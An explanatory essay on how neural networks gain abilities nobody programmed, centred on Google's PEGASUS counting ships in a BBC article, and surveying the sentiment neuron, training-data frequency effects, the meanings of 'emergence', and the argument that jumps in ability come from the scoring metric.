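# Unprogrammed abilities in neural networks: emergence, prediction, and telling generalisation from surface pattern matching

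## A summarising program that counted ships

A neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such networks often have unprogrammed abilities, meaning abilities that no one coded by hand or set as a separate training goal. Researchers study where these abilities come from, whether anyone can predict them, and how to tell a real ability from a lucky answer or reliance on superficial patterns in the data. A small case from 2020 raises all three questions.

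In June 2020 Google released PEGASUS, a program that summarises documents. A post on the company's research blog, *PEGASUS* (Liu and Zhao, 2020), presented the program's summary of a BBC article about decommissioned warships in Portsmouth Harbour. The article listed HMS Cumberland, HMS Campbeltown, HMS Chatham and HMS Cornwall, and the summary called them "four Royal Navy frigates". The input text contained neither the word "four" nor the figure 4. Its numbers were the 22 of "Type 22 frigate", a deadline of 23 January, a crew of about 280, a price of £3m, and "one", in the phrase "at least one of the frigates". Liu and Zhao pointed out that a program could not have arrived at "four" by copying passages from the source.

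The word "four" does appear in the article on the BBC's website, *Navy frigates in Portsmouth 'to be sunk or scrapped'*, which opens with a sentence about bids to recycle "four Royal Navy frigates" or turn some of them into artificial reefs. (The page is undated, but the government's sale notice, *Commercial sale of Type 22 frigates*, gives a deadline of 23 January 2013, so the article comes from early that year.) Because of how Google trained the program, it never received that opening sentence as part of the article.

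### How Google trained PEGASUS

A neural network represents text as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible output. The numbers that training adjusts, mostly these multipliers, are the network's parameters. *PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on the program, lists 568 million parameters for the largest PEGASUS network. That was modest even in 2020, about a twentieth as many as T5, another Google network of the time. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives a range of under a billion to many trillions of parameters for current language models.

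Such a network takes in and produces text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The final design in *PEGASUS* (2019) has a vocabulary of 96,000 tokens.

PEGASUS is a transformer, a kind of network in which each layer updates the numbers that represent each token based on the other tokens. It has a 16-layer encoder, which processes the article, and a 16-layer decoder, which produces the summary one token at a time.

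In the attention step, the network computes, for each token, a weight for the tokens around it and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, illustrate this with a sentence in which the word "it" refers to an animal. The transformer puts a heavy weight on the word "animal" when processing "it".

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the text it ought to produce. Suppose the right answer has T tokens, and the network gave the first of them a probability p₁, the second p₂, and so on. In its basic form the loss is then

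loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

A token the network gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The formula is the same for every token, whether the token is "the", "frigates" or "four". After each batch of examples, the training software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

Google applied this procedure in two stages. The first was pre-training, which means training on a large general body of text before the network meets the task that its makers have in mind. Other groups had pre-trained their networks by hiding words or short stretches of text and having the network fill them in. Zhang and colleagues hypothesised that an exercise closer to summarising would give better results, and they hid whole sentences instead. They called the method gap-sentence generation, and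 it works as follows:

1. The software scores every sentence in a document by how many words it shares with the rest of the document. The score, ROUGE-1, is a standard measure of overlap between two texts, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. It selects the sentences with the highest scores, on the assumption that a sentence which shares many words with the rest is probably an important one.
3. It removes these sentences and leaves a marker in each gap.
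4. The network has to produce the missing sentences, one after another, from what remains.

In the large network, the software selected 45% of the sentences but left a fifth of those in place, which encouraged the network to copy when copying was appropriate. Liu and Zhao conceded that the exercise may look impossible even for a person, and they did not expect the network to do it perfectly. The exercise works with any document, and nobody has to write a summary first, so Zhang and colleagues could use 350 million web pages for one version of the network and 1.5 billion news and news-like articles for another. Each version trained for 500,000 steps with 8,192 examples per step, or about 4.1 billion examples in all. A further version trained on both collections for three times as many steps. Liu and Zhao do not say which version produced the ship summaries.

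In experiments on a smaller network of 223 million parameters, pre-training raised the ROUGE-1 score of its summaries, measured against human ones, from 30.8 to 39.8 on the news articles described below. The choice of sentences to hide made far less difference. Hiding random sentences gave 39.3, and hiding the first ones in the document gave 39.2.

The second stage was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a single task. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the network on twelve collections of documents with summaries, and the frigate article comes from one of these, XSum. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Stories on the BBC's website usually open with a single sentence that sums them up, typically written by the same author. Narayan and colleagues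 removed that sentence from each article and used it as the model answer, with the rest of the article as the input. The word "four" was missing from the text about the frigates because it was in the removed sentence.

The average XSum article is 431 words long, and the average summary is 23. Copying works poorly on XSum because more than a third of the distinct words in the summaries do not appear in the articles. Even a method that always picks the best single sentence from the article by checking against the human summary scores only 29.8 on ROUGE-1, compared with 47.2 for the large PEGASUS network.

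Narayan and colleagues divided the articles at random into 204,045 for training, 11,332 for choosing settings, and 11,334 for a test set. Developers keep a test set out of fine-tuning so that they can measure how a network does on material it was not trained on. The version of PEGASUS pre-trained on news went through the training articles about a hundred times during fine-tuning.

Paid raters, who did not know which summaries were which, gave the network's sentences for 100 XSum articles an average of 3.0 on a five-point scale, level with the BBC's own sentences. But a fluent summary could still be wrong. The opening sentence of a news story, which XSum uses as the summary, often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the story, so a network trained on such sentences has to supply details that are missing from its input. One sample output in *PEGASUS* summarises an article about thieves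 who took an unspecified "animal" from a pet shop in Pengam, Wales. The BBC's sentence identified an African Grey parrot valued at £900. The network wrote that a Yorkshire terrier worth £100,000 had been stolen in Stoke-on-Trent. Because the network can invent details in this way, a number that appears in the summary but not in the article is weak evidence of counting, even when the number is correct.

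### The test with five articles

Liu and Zhao asked about the frigates, "Was this a fluke or did the model actually count?" A fluke here means a correct result that would not recur on fresh inputs of the same kind. Other explanations were also possible, because the BBC had run an earlier story headlined *Four Royal Navy frigates in Portsmouth Harbour for sale*, and 15% to 20% of XSum's test set overlapped with the web pages used in pre-training.

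Their test was to add and remove ships and see whether the number in the summary changed to match. They edited only the list of names. Every other sentence stayed as it was, from the bidding deadline to the closing remark about the sale of the aircraft carrier HMS Ark Royal for scrap. For the additions they made up two ships, HMS Google and HMS Alphabet, after their employer and its parent company. With the original article this made five versions, here in order of the number of ships:

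| Ships named in the article | Correct number | Number in the summary | What else the summary contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Google, HMS Alphabet | 2 | "Two" | The frigates are to go for scrap and are unlikely to survive |
| HMS Cumberland, HMS Campbeltown, HMS Cornwall | 3 | "three" | No one has proposed to preserve them |
| HMS Cumberland, HMS Campbeltown, HMS Chatham, HMS Cornwall (the original) | 4 | "four" | No one has proposed to preserve them |
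| HMS Cumberland, HMS Campbeltown, HMS Chatham, HMS Google, HMS Cornwall | 5 | "five" | No one has submitted a bid |
| HMS Cumberland, HMS Campbeltown, HMS Chatham, HMS Google, HMS Alphabet, HMS Cornwall | 6 | "Seven" | The frigates are about to go on sale |

The program gives the right number for two, three, four and five ships and the wrong number for six. Randomness is unlikely to explain the differences between the summaries. Under the settings in the technical paper, the program keeps the eight most promising partial summaries as it writes and outputs the best complete one, without any random draw. If Liu and Zhao used the same procedure for the ships, the same article would have produced the same summary each time, and any differences between rows would be due to the names.

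The summaries for three and four ships are identical except for the number, as one would hope if the network had a count and put it into a fixed sentence. In the other rows the whole sentence changes, and sometimes it is false. The summary with five ships has the right number but says there were no bids, while in the article a spokeswoman declines to discuss "the number or nature of the bids received". The summary with two ships presents scrapping as settled, but the article puts the final decision in the spring. The summary with six ships describes a sale as still to come when it was already under way. Liu and Zhao's test measured only the number, so a summary could be correct by that test and still contain other errors.

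The researchers thought the network had apparently learned to count small numbers of items in a list. They called this "impressive as it was not explicitly programmed into the model" and saw in it a limited amount of symbolic reasoning, the rule-based handling of symbols such as numbers, which programmers ordinarily have to write out as code. But because of the sixth ship, they wrote that the model "does not yet generalize as elegantly as we would hope".

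The ability was unprogrammed in the sense that Google's researchers wrote no counting routine. They did design the network, invent the exercise with the missing sentences and choose the articles, and each of these decisions may have contributed to the outcome. It is unclear whether anyone could have foreseen the ability. The technical paper reports scores on twelve summarising tasks, and counting is not among them; Liu and Zhao found the ability in a finished network, through a single sentence about frigates. It is also unclear how much five summaries can show, since all five come from one article and the last is wrong.

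## What it means that an ability was not programmed

When Liu and Zhao wrote that the ship counting "was not explicitly programmed", they could have meant any of four things:

- No one wrote code for counting.
- Counting was not a training goal of its own.
- The training data contained no examples of counting.
- The designers did not expect the network to count.

The claim about code is true of everything a trained network does. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a philosophical paper on large language models, gives the example of a network that learns from many pictures of cats to recognise cats in new pictures. No one writes a rule for what a cat looks like, and no one can easily read such a rule off the parameters later. But the developers wanted this ability and trained the network to have it, so its success surprises nobody. Nobody coded PEGASUS's ability to summarise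 either. If the absence of code were enough to make an ability surprising, its summaries would be as surprising as its counting. Any surprise about the counting must therefore come from the claims about goals, examples or expectations.

None of these claims is about the size of the network. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. An ability can be unprogrammed without meeting that definition.

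### How training can reward counting without naming it

Google did not set counting as a training goal, but the loss falls whenever the network gives a higher probability to the right token, which is sometimes a count.

Suppose a journalist's opening sentence has 23 tokens, one of them "four", and the article below it names four ships. A network that has learned only that a small number belongs in that position might give "two", "three", "four" and "five" a probability of 0.25 each. The token "four" then adds 1.39 to the sum in the loss formula. A network that gives "four" a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. Averaged over the 23 tokens, this lowers the loss on the sentence by about 0.06. The gain is small, but training still shifts the parameters towards it. Examples like this are an implicit training signal because they reward an ability that nobody has named or labelled. Pre-training supplies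 the same signal whenever a removed sentence contains a total and the remaining text lists the items.

The frigate article is such an example, since the BBC's sentence contained "four" and the article listed the four names. Narayan and colleagues split their articles at random, so the training part of XSum almost certainly contains many other articles that list people or objects under a sentence giving their number. The claim that the data held no examples is therefore true only in the narrow sense that no BBC article listed HMS Google among the frigates in Portsmouth.

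There is no published figure for how many XSum summaries contain a number derived by counting. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used software to identify quantities in XSum's summaries. They found at least one quantity, such as a date, a sum of money or a plain number, in 55% of the summaries, and a plain number in 25%. In the test set, fewer than 16% of the summaries have quantity tokens that also appear in the article, so most of the quantities can't be copied from it. Some may be totals, while others may be facts that the journalist left out of the rest of the story or numbers that the article writes in another form. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales*, picked out 10,657 XSum articles with a whole number in the summary, but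 XSum has no labels for how a reader could derive the number.

A quarter of the 204,045 training summaries is about 51,000. Even if only one in a hundred of those included a count of things named in the article, there would be about 500 examples, and PEGASUS went through each training article about a hundred times.

The closest thing to a measurement is *NumHG* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 27,746 articles from the American news website Newser, each with exactly one number in its headline. Paid annotators recorded how to obtain that number from the text. In 65% of cases it could be copied, and in another 17% a word had to be converted to a figure, such as "nine" to 9. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division together made up about 5%. The scheme had no category for counting the items in a list, so it does not settle the question about ships. After fine-tuning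 on these headlines, PEGASUS produced the right number for 70% of the copied ones and 58% of those that required numerical reasoning.

On XSum the numbers are harder to predict. The fine-tuned networks that Qian and colleagues tested, which did not include PEGASUS, matched the journalist's number for only 29% to 39% of the articles. When the number can't be worked out from the article, the network can still lower its loss by favouring numbers that are common in similar stories. Training therefore rewards counting on some sentences and good guesses on many others.

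There is no record that the designers predicted this result or ruled it out. Liu and Zhao's question about whether it was a fluke suggests that they had not counted on it.

### Sentiment, summaries and sums

A similar case predates ship counting. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI, an AI company, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the network, which processes text one byte at a time (for English, usually one character) and carries 4,096 numbers forward from each byte to the next. Each number is the output of one unit, or artificial neuron. The network's only training goal was to predict the next byte, and training took about a month.

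The researchers then checked whether the 4,096 numbers held information about sentiment, meaning whether a review is favourable or unfavourable. Without changing the network, they fitted a linear readout, a simple formula that recovers a quantity from a network's internal activity, to film reviews that people had labelled. The readout was right 91.8% of the time on a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, against 90.2% for the best earlier system.

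Nearly all of this information was in a single unit. A cut-off on that unit's value classified 92.3% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the researchers held its value at 1, the network wrote favourable reviews, and when they held it at −1, mostly unfavourable ones with some praise mixed in.

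Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the network represented sentiment so compactly, but they thought it probably learned sentiment because the tone of a review helps to predict its wording. Someone who has just complained that a hammock tore on the first day is unlikely to end with a recommendation, so a network that keeps track of the complaint will predict the ending better. This is an implicit training signal like the one for counting, except that almost every review contains it.

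The discovery of the "sentiment neuron", as people came to call it, was only partly an accident. The researchers had chosen Amazon reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, but they didn't expect to find it in a single unit. The choice of data also limited the result. On Yelp reviews of businesses, their method was right 95.2% of the time, slightly less often than a simple formula based on short phrases. They thought one reason was that product reviews lack details such as hospitality and location, which matter for businesses.

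OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, only to predict web text, but the model could summarise a text when a user typed "TL;DR" after it. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online put it before a short version of a long post. The summaries were weak. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 8.3 on news articles by ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words, while PEGASUS scored 13.3 before fine-tuning and 21.5 after it. One Reddit forum requires a "TL;DR" summary in every post, and a network trained on web pages has probably processed text that follows this pattern, where predicting what comes after the abbreviation means writing a summary. The researchers who chose the prompt presumably knew the convention and had some hope that it would work.

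A year later, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly 76.9% of the time without a worked example in the prompt, as Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) report in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They pointed out that the model might be repeating sums from its training data, which OpenAI had not released.

The table compares the four abilities. It has no column for hand-written code because the entry would be "no" in every row.

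| Ability | A training goal of its own? | Examples in the training data? | Expected by the makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting ships (PEGASUS) | No | Almost certainly, about other things | No recorded forecast |
| Tracking sentiment (the network trained on Amazon reviews) | No | Yes, in nearly every review | Hoped for, but not in a single unit |
| Summarising after "TL;DR" (GPT-2) | No | Probably, in online posts | Probably hoped for |
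| Adding two-digit numbers (GPT-3) | No | Probably, but the data are not public | Unclear |

There is no good reason to think that the training data lacked examples in any of these cases. It is harder to tell whether the network learned particular answers from those examples or a method that also works on new inputs.

### Tracing abilities to the training data

Razeghi and colleagues studied this question with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in that text and gave the model multiplication and addition problems with two solved examples in each prompt. Then they compared its accuracy on the most common and the least common tenth of the numbers:

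gap = accuracy on the most common 10% − accuracy on the least common 10%

A model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well with numbers that are common in its training text and numbers that are rarer. The gap between the two was 78 percentage points for multiplication and 17 for addition. The model did more than 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the training text.

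This is a correlation, and common numbers may also be easier for other reasons, such as being round. The gap was also largest where the model was weakest. GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right and 88% of the additions. With eight examples, it was almost perfect at converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. The gap nearly vanished on that task because near-perfect scores leave little room for one. Heavy dependence on common numbers may be typical of a skill that a network has only partly learned. The same could hold for ships if news sentences mention "two" or "three" of something more often than "six", but nobody has tested PEGASUS for this.

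Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went from the frequency of numbers to individual documents. The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the network again and compare the answers. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with a formula:

influence of document x on an answer ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

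Here ∇L(x) lists how the loss on the document changes with each parameter, and ∇f does the same for the logarithm of the answer's probability. H describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. A positive result means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

They applied an approximation of this formula to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

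The documents that influenced the models' reasoning tended to show a method. Text or code that explained how to calculate a slope was among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers.

The ranking covered only a sample of the training data and ignored fine-tuning. The larger model may have relied on documents that gave the exact answers but were too rare to appear in the sample. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents with those answers did not rank near the top. They also chose only tasks on which a model was right at least 80% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about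 skills as unreliable as GPT-J's multiplication.

If counting in PEGASUS resembles answering the slope questions, the training documents that led it to write "four Royal Navy frigates" need not be about ships. They could be reports that name three victims or five towns and also give the total.

Later work suggests a similar division between facts and methods. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an analysis by Wang and colleagues (2025) of Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the models' output probabilities followed the frequency of related phrases in the training text. As model size increased, the connection grew stronger on trivia questions but weaker on school mathematics problems and translation.

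Examples in the training data may not be enough, however. Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with a small amount of text dense in facts. When the fact-dense share was below a certain threshold, a model memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The threshold was lower for larger models. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, which training allocates where it reduces the loss most. They saw similar thresholds on simple reasoning tasks, including calculating slopes. By this account, a small network could train on the same BBC articles as PEGASUS and never learn to count, because counting would reduce the loss on too few sentences.

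Another explanation is that many supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, which is the use of examples in the prompt, and from fine-tuning that makes models better at following instructions. Lu and colleagues made this argument in 2023, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) summarise it in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. On this view, the models have gained one general skill rather than many separate ones.

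The results for GPT-J lend this some support. With no examples in the prompt it got 1.6% of the additions right, and with two examples it got 88%. But two solved sums cannot teach addition, so the ability to add must already come from training, and the examples only show which task to do and in what form to answer. When Razeghi and colleagues replaced the word "plus" with the symbol #, so that the model had to work out the operation from the examples, it got only 26% right even with sixteen examples. In-context learning is also an unprogrammed ability, which develops while a model trains to predict text, so the argument reduces the number of abilities that need explaining but leaves at least that one. The argument does not apply to the ships, since PEGASUS received only the article, with no examples of counting.

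### Is the surprise only in the observer?

If the data contained the signal all along, perhaps an unprogrammed ability surprises only people who have not studied the data. Krakauer and colleagues take a similar position. They object to calling an ability emergent merely because it is unexpected or no one explicitly trained for it, and they think ordinary words such as "learning" and "compression" describe most of these cases well enough. They contrast trained networks with quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms are arranged, although no one designed or trained it to do so. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit a vast body of human text, so it is less remarkable that some of what is in the text turns up in the model.

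Havlík thinks the observer's ignorance is only part of the explanation. The arithmetic inside each artificial neuron is simple and fully known, but in practice no one can derive a large network's abilities from it. He calls this "creation without understanding" and compares it to other complex systems in nature. But his argument also applies to the cat recogniser, because the gap between a network's parts and its behaviour exists even when the network does exactly what its developers trained it to do. The argument therefore does not explain what is special about an ability that nobody asked for.

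An experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) gives better evidence for a gap between training goal and result. They further trained copies of Llama 2, a mainly English language model with 7 billion parameters, on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. Some copies received only the new language, and others received a mixture that was one-fifth English. The two kinds of copy became almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. Within the first 2,000 training steps, the copies without English lost nearly all their ability to learn from examples in the prompt. The two kinds of copy were trained on different text, so the experiment does not show one goal leading to two outcomes. But anyone who measured only how well the copies predicted the new language would have missed the difference in their other abilities.

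Surprise depends on the observer. Radford and colleagues had less reason to be surprised than someone who knew only that their network predicted bytes, and a person who had read a few thousand XSum summaries before Google trained PEGASUS might well have guessed that it would learn something about totals. But that person could not have told from the loss exactly what it would learn. The loss is the same whether the network arrives at "four" by counting the names, estimating from the length of the list or picking the number most common in stories about warships. For an article with four ships, all three methods may give the same summary, and they differ only on other articles, such as the one with six.

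## What makes an ability emergent, and whether the jump comes from the measure

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability by comparing small models with large ones. Physicists, biologists and philosophers had already used "emergent" for decades, mostly to mean something else, so whether ship counting is emergent depends on which meaning is used.

### Wholes and parts

In the physics essay *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone who knows those laws can work out from them how large collections of particles behave. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule with twice the weight, inverts at a tenth of the rate,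 and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts, though all three obey the same laws. Physicists also knew every law needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, thirty years before they explained it.

McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025) surveys the idea across the sciences. It calls a property emergent if a whole system has it but the individual parts do not. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. People often also associate emergence with unpredictability and sudden change, but McKenzie notes that nobody has established whether either is necessary or sufficient for it.

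In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield brought this way of thinking to neural networks. Hopfield's network is a memory made of simple units, each with the value 1 or −1. To store a pattern, one gives two units a positive connection if their values in the pattern agree and a negative one if they differ. Each unit then takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others. As *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* explains, the stored memories are the stable states in which a quantity called the energy is at a low point. *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem*, a biology paper that uses such a network, gives the formula:

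E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the connection between units i and j. Suppose five units store one pattern, with connections of 1 or −1. The energy of the pattern is −10. Flipping one unit raises the energy to −2. The other four units then push it back to its old value, and the network recovers the pattern. No single unit contains the memory, and a larger network still works after losing some of its units. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews similar models of how cells take on their types and how molecules assemble themselves. Hopfield built the network to be a memory, so an ability can be emergent in this sense and still be what its designer wanted.

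Philosophers distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. For Mark Bedau, a property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but can be discovered only by simulating the system step by step. David Chalmers calls a property weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the laws governing the parts, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from facts about the parts even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. A network's summaries are not strongly emergent, because someone with its parameters and enough time could calculate them by hand.

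### Size or internal structure

Wei and colleagues took their general idea of emergence from Anderson, who compared wholes with their parts, but their definition compares models of different sizes. It implies that nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extending the trend of the smaller models.

Krakauer and colleagues think this leaves out what made emergence useful in physics. Engineers can predict how a fluid will flow from a few quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following any molecule. Krakauer and colleagues would call an ability of a language model emergent only if the network has formed a similarly compressed description and relies on it. They give five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

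- A new internal organisation appears as the system grows.
- The system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes.
- The system uses compressed internal representations.
- It finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities.
- What it acquires on one task also works on others.

They don't call an ability emergent just because a model performs well, since training may have put the behaviour in piece by piece. Sudden improvement isn't enough either, because a computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, and nobody calls the finished program emergent. Their best candidate among language models is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to form an internal picture of the board, and size played no part in this. They still have doubts, since a later study described the picture as a large bag of rules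 of thumb.

The table applies each sense to the ships.

| Sense of "emergent" | What it requires | Does ship counting qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The whole has a property that its parts lack | Yes, as does every ability of a network |
| Collective function | Many simple units produce the ability together | Probably, but nobody has identified the units |
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | Only step-by-step simulation reveals it | Probably, since nobody knows a shortcut |
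| Weak emergence (Chalmers) | It is unexpected given the laws of the parts | Yes |
| Strong emergence (Chalmers) | Nobody could deduce it, even in principle | No |
| Size | Smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | Unknown |
| Compressed description | The network forms a simpler internal description and uses it | Unknown |

The last two entries are unknown for different reasons. Liu and Zhao showed the counting in only one network, so there is nothing to compare it with. Running the five articles through Google's smaller PEGASUS network would have given a first comparison. The compressed description would have to be something like an internal tally of names, which you can't find by reading summaries.

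Havlík argues that disputes about measures and thresholds miss what emergence is, because an ability belongs to the whole network and not to any single neuron. But that is true of every ability, so a developer can't use it to predict which abilities a larger model will have. The dispute over jumps is about that prediction problem, and it uses the definition of emergence based on model size.

### The evidence for jumps

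Wei and colleagues collected results that others had published on several families of language models. They measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations in training. One of their examples is a test from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, that involves adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters).

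Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model and the largest Chinchilla model, from Google's sister company DeepMind, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and proposed training a model that could use the words on both sides of a gap. But Google's PaLM, a larger model with the same basic design, did better than guessing. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about five times as many as the larger of the two earlier training runs. Extending the trend from the earlier models would not have predicted this improvement.

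Wei later listed many more cases in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. Most came from BIG-bench (67) and MMLU (51). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from school history to professional medicine.

The thresholds are less definite than they look. Krakauer and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Whether the ability is "present" at 13 billion depends on whether 8% counts. Thresholds also differ between model families. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion barely beat it or failed to. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or a different way of splitting up numbers may explain this. The model sizes are also far apart. PaLM, for example, came in versions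 of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so even a gradual rise between two of them would look like a leap.

### How a measure can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument has four steps:

1. As models grow, the loss per token falls smoothly. For illustration, they let it follow a simple curve, loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative.
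2. The probability p that the model gives to the right token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent of one another, the model gets all of them right with a probability of about p^L.
4. For long answers, p^L stays near zero until p is fairly high, and then climbs steeply.

For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers work out as follows:

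| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token | Whole answer right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |

The last column, L(1 − p), falls by one for every rise of 0.1 in p, so counting wrong tokens shows steady progress. When whole answers are scored instead, the same three models go from almost complete failure to success on most questions.

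The GPT-3 results on three-digit addition fit this rather well. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the chance of getting a single digit right is the cube root of the score, or 22%, 43% and 93% for the three models. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy on whole answers improves about three times as fast between the second and third models as between the first and second, while accuracy on single digits improves somewhat more slowly than it did between the first two. This is only a rough check, since some sums have four digits and a model may treat several digits as one token.

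One assumption is that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is not really true. If a model that gets one digit wrong tends to get the others wrong too, whole answers are right more often than p^L. If the tokens are always right or wrong together, the score is p, and requiring the whole answer doesn't change the shape of the curve. Another assumption is that loss on the test's answers falls smoothly with scale. The well-known scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating scale to loss, don't establish this, because they describe an average over all the training text, and sums are a tiny part of it.

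Small test sets make the effect stronger. A model that gets 0.6% of answers right has about a 55% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions, and its developers may conclude that it can't do the task at all. With 1,000 questions, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

### Changing the measure on real models

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on the four publicly available sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the researchers scored whole answers, accuracy on the longer ones showed the familiar jump as the models grew. When they instead counted the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

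For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. They applied a score that is high when the total change across model sizes is large compared with the typical change from one size to the next. By this score, at most 5 of the 39 measures in BIG-bench showed any possible emergence. In Wei's hand-made list, more than 92% of the BIG-bench cases came from two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The 92% figure is weaker evidence if many tasks use these two measures anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other scores did not jump.

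They also deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters but abruptly when they had to classify several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a measure can create a jump where the underlying change is smooth, but not that this happened in any particular published case. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities.

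Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, saying there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But the experiments compare smaller and larger networks under different measures. They don't test whether a network can do things its neurons can't, which is what Anderson and McKenzie mean by emergence.

### Thresholds that remain

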